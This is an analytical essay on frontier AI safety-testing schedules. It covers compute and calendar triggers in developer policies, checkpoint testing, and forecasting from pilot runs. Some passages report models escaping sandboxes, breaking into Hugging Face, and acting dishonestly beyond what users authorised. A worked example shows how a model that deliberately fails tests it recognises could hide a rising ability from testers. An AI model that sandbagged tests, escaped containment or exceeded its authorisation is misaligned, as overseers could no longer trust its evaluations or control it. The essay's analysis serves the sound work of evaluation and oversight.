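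The fourfold trigger would not have prevented this, because it applied to the pretrained model, and only the six-month limit covered improvements made after training. On these figures, compute and algorithms alone grow 11.8-fold a year and take almost seven months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit would come first. The figures are rough averages for the leading models of 2018 to 2024, and Anthropic's own models may have improved more slowly in any given half-year.

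Testing also takes time. Anthropic hoped to finish each full assessment and the decision that followed within about a month. If compute grows 35-fold a year, it grows by a further factor of 1.3 in that month.

Anthropic kept both triggers in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. By Epoch AI's rough figures, Opus 4 took five to six times as much effective compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it would have passed the fourfold mark before its training ended. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so it could in principle have anticipated this.

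### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose the shortest interval of the three companies. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI said it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The second trigger is valuable because a breakthrough makes effective compute hard to estimate. The reasoning techniques behind GPT-5 would surely have qualified.

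OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. It would strengthen its security if it forecast that a model would reach the High level, without waiting for a test to confirm it, and the team responsible would report to the company's leaders every month. A twofold testing interval can work with a much smaller buffer than a fourfold one, but some buffer is still necessary, and OpenAI's depended on the quality of its forecasts. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, calls this dependence the biggest danger, since forecasts are most likely to fail when something discontinuous happens. The post also warns that a company can easily meet the formal requirements of such a framework while ignoring its purpose.

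In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the twofold rule with a commitment to test any new or updated system that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold for which the company hasn't already approved safeguards (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). This covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. It also covers smaller updates that are unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a checkpoint to test during training.

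OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning now let it improve models without as much training as before, and so release them more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep pace with its releases, with pass marks it would set in advance, and occasional deeper studies to check the tests. This is a fair response to the weakness of compute as a measure, but the decision to test during training now depends on a forecast, and a developer is least likely to order an early test of a model whose capabilities it has underestimated.

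OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra internally when it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. If Astra had more than twice the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol, the 2023 rule would have required tests before training finished, though those tests might not have found anything. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute either model took.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company intended to have an adequate buffer but didn't say how large. With a sixfold interval, a buffer has to be larger than sixfold even if the tests are perfect and training stops while they run, so Anthropic's buffer would have been too small. The February 2025 version dropped the fixed intervals. Google DeepMind now sets an alert threshold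 for each test, which should flag a model that may become dangerous before the next round of tests, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

### Reports and judgement in 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 has no compute interval. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. If, between reports, it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last one, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. For an internal model within the reports' scope, it has 30 days to do the same.

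Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. That argument is about whether to pause alone and has little bearing on how often to test. Anthropic also said it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. This is more relevant to testing intervals, because a sixfold buffer below a threshold means little if the company can't say which test would detect it.

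That same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds at the time. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised to write such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

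Effective compute still appears in version 3.4, from July 2026, but Anthropic uses it there to explain what counts as a doubling in the speed of progress. The company compares the pace of progress with the pace it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A doubling counts whether Anthropic has already observed it or only expects it, so the company doesn't have to wait for new models to show the acceleration.

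| Policy | Compute trigger | Calendar trigger | Other triggers | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4×, including mid-training | Every 3 months | – | 6× |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× | – | Major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6× | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | – | No figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months of elicitation gains | Decision of the responsible official | Informal forecasts |
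| OpenAI, April 2025 | – | – | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | No figure |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | – | Report every 3 to 6 months | "Significantly more capable" model | No figure |

The last row concerns publication, and Anthropic may well test its models more often than it reports on them.

### What the law requires

A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A law would be harder to change, but European law doesn't set a testing interval either. The EU AI Act sets a single threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model at 10²⁶ is subject to the same duties as one just over 10²⁵, and no increase in compute between those levels requires a new test.

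Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, but they have to justify their choice. The Code doesn't specify how much training compute can grow between tests. One company could choose to test at every doubling of compute and another every three months, and a regulator would have to judge whether each had given a good reason.

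### Compute, the calendar and judgement as triggers

The main advantage of a compute interval is that it adjusts to the speed of progress. The following table shows how two of Anthropic's figures for the yearly growth of effective compute would change if progress doubled in speed.

| Growth per year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to grow 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× (example from 2026) | 1.7× | 3× | 7.6 months |
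| 81× (the same at double speed) | 3× | 9× | 3.8 months |
| 35× (estimate from 2024) | 2.4× | 5.9× | 4.7 months |
| 1,225× (the same at double speed) | 5.9× | 35× | 2.3 months |

If progress doubles in speed, a developer that tests at each fourfold increase has to test twice as often. A developer that tests every six months can keep its schedule, but the growth between tests rises from 3× to 9×, or from 5.9× to 35×. OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement describes even faster progress, with AI research producing an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 every four weeks. A company that tested quarterly would then go through about three such improvements between tests.

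The time needed for good tests also limits how short a compute interval can be. If full assessments take a month and effective compute grows fourfold in 2.3 months, a company that tests at every fourfold increase spends nearly half its time testing. It would have to slow down, find a faster way to test or accept weaker results. Anthropic's teams were already struggling with a three-month schedule in 2024.

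A compute interval is also harder to dispute when a test is due. Before a run starts, a developer can estimate when the run will reach four times the effective compute of the last tested model, and can book the staff and computers for the tests. By contrast, a company decides whether a model is "significantly more capable" when it already has the model and customers are waiting, and it has to run some tests first to decide honestly.

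Judgement is more useful than compute for recognising progress that doesn't come from larger training runs. A person can see that a new training technique or set of tools has made an old model much more useful to an attacker. GPT-5, for example, would not have triggered a rule based on a fourfold increase in raw compute.

The calendar trigger requires no estimates, so it is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check. It also catches slow improvements in elicitation that never add up to an obvious event. Anthropic used it for this purpose in 2023 and 2024 alongside the compute trigger, with testing due at whichever came first. A developer that now relies on the calendar could recover much of the compute trigger's protection by estimating, before each interval begins, how much effective compute will grow during it, and shortening the interval if the growth is too large, as ninefold growth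 in six months would be.

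## Testing checkpoints during a training run

A training run that uses ten times as much compute as its predecessor passes two, four and eight times the predecessor's compute along the way. A developer can test the model at each of these doublings without training extra models from scratch, because developers already save checkpoints regularly in case the hardware fails. It is harder to measure a partly trained model's capabilities accurately before the run moves on.

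### The calendar of a tenfold run

The developer saves a checkpoint, copies it and gives the copy enough further training to make it testable. Testers then check the copy for dangerous abilities. If the results are well below the alarm level, the main run continues from the original checkpoint. Otherwise the developer stops the run or pauses it until it has better safeguards.

Suppose the run lasts 100 days at a constant speed. After t days, the model has had t/10 times its predecessor's compute, so it matches its predecessor's compute on day 10 and reaches 2× on day 20, 4× on day 40 and 8× on day 80. On a logarithmic scale, it is halfway from the predecessor's compute to the finished model's by day 32. The last 20 days increase compute by a factor of only 1.25.

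If a round of tests takes 14 days and training continues meanwhile, compute grows by a factor of (t + 14)/t before the results arrive:

| Tests begin | Compute at the start | Compute when results arrive | Growth during the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 1× | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| Day 20 | 2× | 3.4× | 1.7× |
| Day 40 | 4× | 5.4× | 1.35× |
| Day 80 | 8× | 9.4× | 1.18× |

To have results before the model passes 4×, the developer has to start testing by day 26, when the model is only at 2.6×.

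How much the tests help depends greatly on whether training stops while they run. The next table shows how far past the threshold the model would be when the developer found out, assuming that the tests are perfectly accurate and that the threshold lies just above a level the model has already passed safely.

| Threshold just above | Test only the finished model | Test at each doubling, keep training | Test at each doubling, pause for results |
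|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10× | 3.4× | 2× |
| 2× | 5× | 2.7× | 2× |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.35× | 2× |
| 8× | 1.25× | 1.25× | 1.25× |

Testing on day 80 without a pause barely reduces the overshoot, because the results come on day 94, when the run is nearly over. That is still 20 days sooner than if testing began on day 100, which could be enough to keep staff from using a dangerous model. Pausing on days 20, 40 and 80 would limit the overshoot to a factor of two but turn a 100-day run into a 142-day one. A compromise that would delay the run less is to run quick automated tests at each doubling of compute and pause only if the results look worrying.

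These dates are all based on raw compute. If better methods make each operation twice as effective, the new model matches its predecessor's effective compute on day 5. A developer that schedules its first test for day 20, at 2× the predecessor's raw compute, would be testing at 4× its effective compute.

### What an unfinished model lacks

A model on day 40 has had as much compute as a finished model from a run four times the size of the predecessor's, but it will usually do worse in tests. One reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Training uses a high learning rate for most of the run to make fast progress, then lowers it towards the end so that the parameters can settle. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to about zero. In a 100-day run, it would be at 90% of its peak on day 20, 65% on day 40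 and 10% on day 80.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) connects the sudden fall in loss during this final cooldown to a theoretical upper bound on the loss:

Ω = T₁/γ + γT₂

Here γ scales the learning rate. Roughly, the first term is the distance the parameters still have to travel, which large adjustments cover faster, and the second is the error that large adjustments cause. The sudden drop comes from the second term. The theory applies to convex problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so the theory doesn't guarantee the close match observed with real loss curves.

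A checkpoint from before the cooldown therefore has some ability that a little more training would bring out. If a cooldown lowered the loss by 2%, and loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, the raw checkpoint would look like a model trained with a third less compute. Anyone who stole the checkpoint could run the cooldown.

The model is also large for the amount of data it has seen. A common rule is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute would use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. On day 10, the new model has been trained with as much compute as its predecessor, but it is 3.2 times as large and has seen less than a third of the data. By day 40, it has about 1.6 times the parameters and 0.63 times the data of a model designed for that amount of compute.

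This mismatch is small for most of the run. Suppose that, at the best balance, parameters and data contribute equally to the part of the loss that training can reduce, and that each contribution falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.3. The mismatch would then waste about a third of the compute used by day 10, a sixth by day 20, 6% by day 40 and under 1% by day 80. It would be even smaller for developers who train smaller models on more data than the rule suggests, to make them cheaper to run.

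The biggest gap is that the checkpoint hasn't been post-trained. A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, use tools or reason at length, so tests of these abilities would find little. Davidson and colleagues found that post-training techniques often improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, far more than the two effects above. A developer with limited time should therefore put most of its effort into post-training the checkpoint.

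### Making a checkpoint testable

The simplest remedy for the high learning rate is a cooldown branch, in which a copy of the checkpoint is trained briefly with a falling learning rate while the main run keeps its high one. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared the cosine schedule with a constant learning rate followed by a linear cooldown over the last 20% of steps. The best runs of each kind performed almost identically at several training lengths. On a longer run of 20 billion tokens (pieces of text), a cooldown over only the last 5% of steps nearly matched cosine when the learning rate fell steeply at first and then more gently.

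This method is convenient for safety testing because the developer doesn't have to decide the length of the run in advance. A branch that cools down on day 40 should be about as good as a run designed to last 40 days, and the main run can continue afterwards unaffected.

To have finished branches at 2×, 4× and 8×, with cooldowns of 5%, the developer would start them on days 19, 38 and 76. They would use as much compute as seven days of the main run. With cooldowns of 20%, the start dates would be days 16, 32 and 64, and the cost would be 28 days of compute. The difference between a 7% and a 28% surcharge could easily decide whether a company does this at all. The evidence for the cheaper version comes from a run much smaller than any frontier run, although *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* also found little benefit in adjusting the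 length of the cooldown when extending a run. (Its experiments on this used models of only 124 and 210 million parameters.)

Fine-tuning the branch adds to the cost. The developer can reuse the instructions, tools and training tasks from its previous model, but these may not suit the new one. For dangerous abilities, the developer should also train the model to attempt harmful tasks, since a refusal doesn't show what the model could do. OpenAI did similar fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to see whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and it described the work as resource-intensive. Repeating this work at every doubling would be expensive.

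Preparation also takes time. If fine-tuning the day-40 branch takes a week and the tests take two, the results arrive on day 61, when the main run has reached 6.1×. By then, compute has grown by a factor of 1.5 since the checkpoint, which would use up the entire margin in Anthropic's first policy and leave none for test error.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Checkpoint tests would be easier to interpret if a half-trained large model had the same abilities as a finished small model with the same loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that this was true of their models, which performed equally well on a range of tasks when their pretraining loss was equal, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. If this holds more generally, the size mismatch on day 40 would matter only through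 its effect on loss.

In the same experiments, models showed no ability on certain tasks until their loss fell below a particular level, and then began to improve. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Du and colleagues found jumps even on measures that gave partial credit, although critics had suspected that some of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If an ability emerges this way, finding no sign of it on days 20 and 40 gives no assurance about day 80. Testing checkpoints frequently will catch the ability soon after it appears, but won't predict when it will appear.

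Du and colleagues kept the training data, the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens the same throughout. A single run comes closest to meeting these conditions, so the result is more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model than for comparing a new model with its predecessor. Even within a run, the conditions no longer hold if the developer switches to better data near the end. Researchers can study this further with public series of checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo, but those models are too weak to show how weapons or hacking abilities develop.

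In November 2026, OpenAI published the first loss figures for its recent models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on text the models hadn't trained on (mainly OpenAI's own code). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

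A developer could use these figures to schedule its tests, for example by testing each time the loss fell by 0.02 instead of at every doubling of compute. Loss takes little compute to measure throughout a run, and it already includes the benefit of better pretraining methods, so the developer wouldn't have to estimate effective compute. It would still need cooldown branches to get a fair figure mid-run. It would also have to reduce the interval over time, because Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest loss possible.

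But loss barely reflects post-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A change in how the models split text may have distorted the comparison a little, but only an enormous distortion could make two models so different in ability look equal. OpenAI also acknowledges that reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss. Equal loss seems to mean equal ability only among models with the same post-training, so testers should give every checkpoint the best post-training they have.

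### Checkpoints during reinforcement learning

Testing schedules based on total compute work poorly for reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 100 days on pretraining and then 20 days on reinforcement learning at the same speed, the second stage adds only a fifth to the total, so a rule that called for tests at every doubling would not require any during it. Yet the model learns to work through long tasks with tools during this stage, and its capabilities may improve much more per operation than in pretraining.

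The developer could instead count doublings of reinforcement-learning compute. These would come on days 2, 4, 8 and 16 of the stage, too close together for two-week tests. If the developer began a full round of tests on day 2 and kept training, it would get the results on day 16, after compute had grown eightfold. To avoid this, it could pause training during the tests or rely on automated tests that take hours. Automated tests are easier to run at this stage than in pretraining, because the model is already attempting tasks and a checkpoint needs much less preparation. The tests must use different tasks from those used in training, because the model may have learned tricks that work only on the training tasks.

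Reinforcement learning can also change what a model is inclined to do. Capability usually rises during a run, so if a late checkpoint lacks an ability, a developer can often infer that the earlier ones lack it too. Developers can't make the same inference about alignment, because it doesn't reliably move in one direction. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. A checkpoint's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a later checkpoint will behave, even if the two are about equally capable.

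Stopping at a stage boundary is much less expensive because OpenAI loses the reinforcement learning but keeps the pretraining. It hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

### What developers say they do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that safety policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after release. If a model reaches a Critical level during development, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for the development itself, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

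OpenAI has described its practice in most detail since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it can't yet match those industries' rigour.

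According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, because a bad checkpoint could otherwise pass on its faults.

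The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for developers to use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models train). This tests whether the sandboxes can contain a model with roughly the abilities of the one being trained. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and focus mainly on alignment, containment and monitoring. They would help a developer decide whether a model was safe to keep training, but they don't replace a schedule of capability tests.

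According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to internal use and another before release. During training, OpenAI evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. That November, it also gave four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal material, including checkpoints. Apollo is to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Nearly all the evidence about what happens during OpenAI's runs still comes from OpenAI, so independent reports based on checkpoints would be a real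 improvement.

An agent can do harm while it is being trained or tested, so testing checkpoints does not make the run itself safe. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A two-week test of a checkpoint could not have interrupted such an incident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

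Between checkpoints, developers must rely on containment and continuous monitoring. During reinforcement learning and tests with tools, OpenAI runs detectors on the internal activity of its more capable models at every token. It sends suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

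Monitoring can also give early warning. thezvi argues that developers should count an attempted violation as an incident even if safeguards block it or the model gives up. That seems right for this purpose, because a checkpoint that tries to escape and fails gives the developer a chance to respond before a later one succeeds.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might hide an ability or behave better than usual. OpenAI expects models to become more aware of both tests and training as their loss falls. Its September guidelines, according to The Indian Express, call for developers to track this awareness and set levels of it at which a run can't go ahead.

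Suppose a model's real success rate at a dangerous task is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive checkpoints. Suppose also that it recognises none of the tests at the first checkpoint, then 10%, 30% and 50% of them, and deliberately fails every one it recognises. Its measured scores would be 20%, 36%, 42% and 40%. A tester could easily conclude that the ability had levelled off after the second checkpoint, even though the real success rate had doubled since then.

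A series of checkpoints does make this kind of deception easier to notice than a single test at the end. Early checkpoints are less likely to recognise a test, so they provide a baseline. If the score stalls while the loss and related abilities keep improving, testers have reason to investigate. They can fine-tune the checkpoint on similar tasks to see whether the score jumps, or look in its written reasoning for signs that it knew about the test. If they could measure the share of tests it recognised, w, they could recover the true rate in this example:

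true success rate = measured rate / (1 − w)

At the third checkpoint, that is 42% / 0.7, or 60%.

The correction works only if the model's reasoning is honest enough to reveal w. OpenAI's guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see this reasoning during training, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking thoughts may learn to produce them whatever it is doing. If a model hid both the ability and its awareness of the test, the formula would return the false score unchanged.

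Hidden misbehaviour is harder to detect than hidden ability. Fine-tuning can show that a model can write an exploit, but no comparable method shows how it would behave if it detected no monitoring. Yudkowsky's example of a system that behaves well until deception benefits it applies to checkpoints as much as to finished models. OpenAI's tests did detect dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra, so models haven't yet learned to hide all such behaviour. As a model gets better at recognising tests, its developer should still put less trust in an alignment test that finds no problems, and should keep the safeguards on the run as strong as they would be after a worse result.

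## Predicting a large run from smaller pilot runs

A developer can try to predict how a large model will perform before training it, by training much smaller models in the same way and extrapolating from their results. This works very well for loss and fairly well for many ordinary test scores. It works worst for abilities that the small models lack entirely, which are likely to include many dangerous ones.

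### The two fits

The developer first settles on a recipe, which covers the model's design, the mix of training data and the rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to the model's size. It trains several small models by that recipe, measures the loss and the task score of each, and fits two curves. The first is the usual scaling law for loss, with a constant c for the part that training can't remove:

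L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

The second gives the task score from the loss:

S(L) = s₀ + r / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here s₀ is the score a model gets by guessing, r is the most that training can add to it, L₀ is the loss at which the model has gained half of r, and k sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped because weak models all score near chance and strong ones all score near the maximum. To make a forecast, the developer puts the planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

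An error in the fitted slope b affects the prediction more the further the developer extrapolates. Suppose that c is zero, that the fit is exactly right at the pilots' scale, where the loss is 2.0, and that the best estimate of b is 0.05 but the true value could be 10% higher or lower. Suppose also that the developer knows the second curve perfectly, with scores running from 0 to 100%, L₀ = 1.45 and k = 20.

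| Compute of planned run, relative to pilots | Predicted loss | Range | Error in terms of compute | Predicted score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.78 | 1.76–1.80 | 1.26× | 0.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 100× | 1.59 | 1.55–1.63 | 1.6× | 6% | 3–11% |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 1.37–1.47 | 2× | 66% | 42–84% |

The error in terms of compute follows a simple rule:

error in orders of magnitude = (error in b / b) × orders of magnitude extrapolated

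At 1,000×, the predicted loss is within 4% of the truth, but the score could be anywhere from 42% to 84%. The example also assumes that the developer knows L₀ and k. In practice, the pilots would score about 0.002%, so the developer would have no data from which to estimate either value and couldn't draw the second curve.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of this method. OpenAI fitted the loss formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss on the company's own codebase, which was excluded from the training data. The prediction was very accurate. When extrapolating to ten thousand times more compute, a 10% error in the slope would have put the prediction off by a factor of 2.5 in compute, so OpenAI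 had presumably measured the slope much more accurately.

Before training finished, OpenAI also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, and found that

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants (this k is unrelated to the one above). Because the formula uses logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. It therefore registers progress long before a model becomes reliable.

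But the logarithm of a zero success rate is undefined, so the formula covers only problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The 15 excluded problems are the most relevant to safety, because the formula would also not cover a dangerous ability that no current model has.

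Testers can get a measurable pass rate on some of these problems by making more attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they need about 3/p attempts, where p is the true pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that is 3,000 attempts. This is practical for a short Python function, but hardly for a simulated attack on a network, which can take a model many steps. AISI reported ten attempts for Claude Mythos Preview. With that many, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing a success only if the true pass rate was at least 26%.

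OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

In 2023, OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. But judging by Pachocki's 2026 post on loss, OpenAI still couldn't tell from a predicted loss what the model would be able to do.

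### Forecasting ordinary test scores

The most careful test of the two-step method used small open models. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 pilot models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of data. They then predicted how two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. Training all the pilots took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest pilot.

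Bhagia and colleagues used a task loss instead of a general loss. A task loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answers on a particular test. Their predictions for both targets were within two percentage points on four tests, including MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The average error over all eight tests was about four points. When they predicted scores directly from model size and data, without the task loss, the average error was more than 30 points.

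Some of the researchers' choices made the problem easier. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, because models with fewer than several billion parameters can't yet pick a lettered option from a list. They also left two especially noisy tests out of the eight. A developer forecasting a hazardous ability can't choose a format that small models can manage if the danger lies in something those models can't do.

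They also found that the more a test's loss fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of the largest pilot, the less accurately the method tended to convert loss into a score for the target (the correlation was 0.82 for the smaller target). A developer could therefore identify which forecasts to distrust before the large run, and report the size of these fluctuations to regulators along with each forecast.

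Scores on other tests are much less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

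Better experiments would presumably make some of the 28 tasks predictable, so 39% shouldn't be read as the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that all their data came from two projects. When they compared ten tasks across two studies, scores on a commonsense test rose and fell in one study but scaled cleanly in the other. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. But a developer can't assume that its own test is predictable. It has to show that earlier forecasts on the same test, for models trained with a similar recipe, were accurate.

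A more recent summary of the field, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), similarly reports that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. It also reports that pretraining loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture and how the model splits text, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This extends the finding about loss-matched checkpoints to separate models, but frontier developers will often change the data, because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model.

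### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities as a paradox and collects examples from several companies. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

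Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. The loss averages over all of it, so it can fall smoothly while performance on a particular task changes quickly, much as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than tomorrow's weather. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the choice of metric. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument that researchers tend to see emergence when they use all-or-nothing scoring, such as exact match, but would see smooth improvement if they measured the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

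Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and counts only if every symbol is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each symbol right, whole answers improve like this:

| Accuracy per symbol | Share of whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Someone who had recorded the accuracy per symbol would have seen steady progress and could have calculated when fully correct answers would become common, even though the first two models produced almost none. But this measure would have provided a warning only if somebody had chosen it before the jump and applied it to the earlier models. Finding a measure that rose smoothly is fairly easy after a jump, because by then everyone knows what the finished ability looks like.

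To find the right measure for a dangerous ability beforehand, evaluators have to break the task into parts and test each one, as AISI did with the 32 steps of its simulated attack. This can fail if they leave out the part that turns out to be hardest. The harm may also be all-or-nothing, since an attack that stops one step short can be harmless. Snell and colleagues say that in policy generally, what people care about may be discontinuous even if the underlying measures are smooth.

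The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, either. Snell and colleagues still found a sharp takeoff on MMLU and on a commonsense test when they scored models by probability, and Du and colleagues had found similar jumps. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For instance, it reports that runs differing only in their random seed can still form two separate clusters of results. The average over many such runs may rise gradually even though each run either has the ability or lacks it. A frontier developer can afford only one large run, and it can't tell from a gradual average which result that run will produce.

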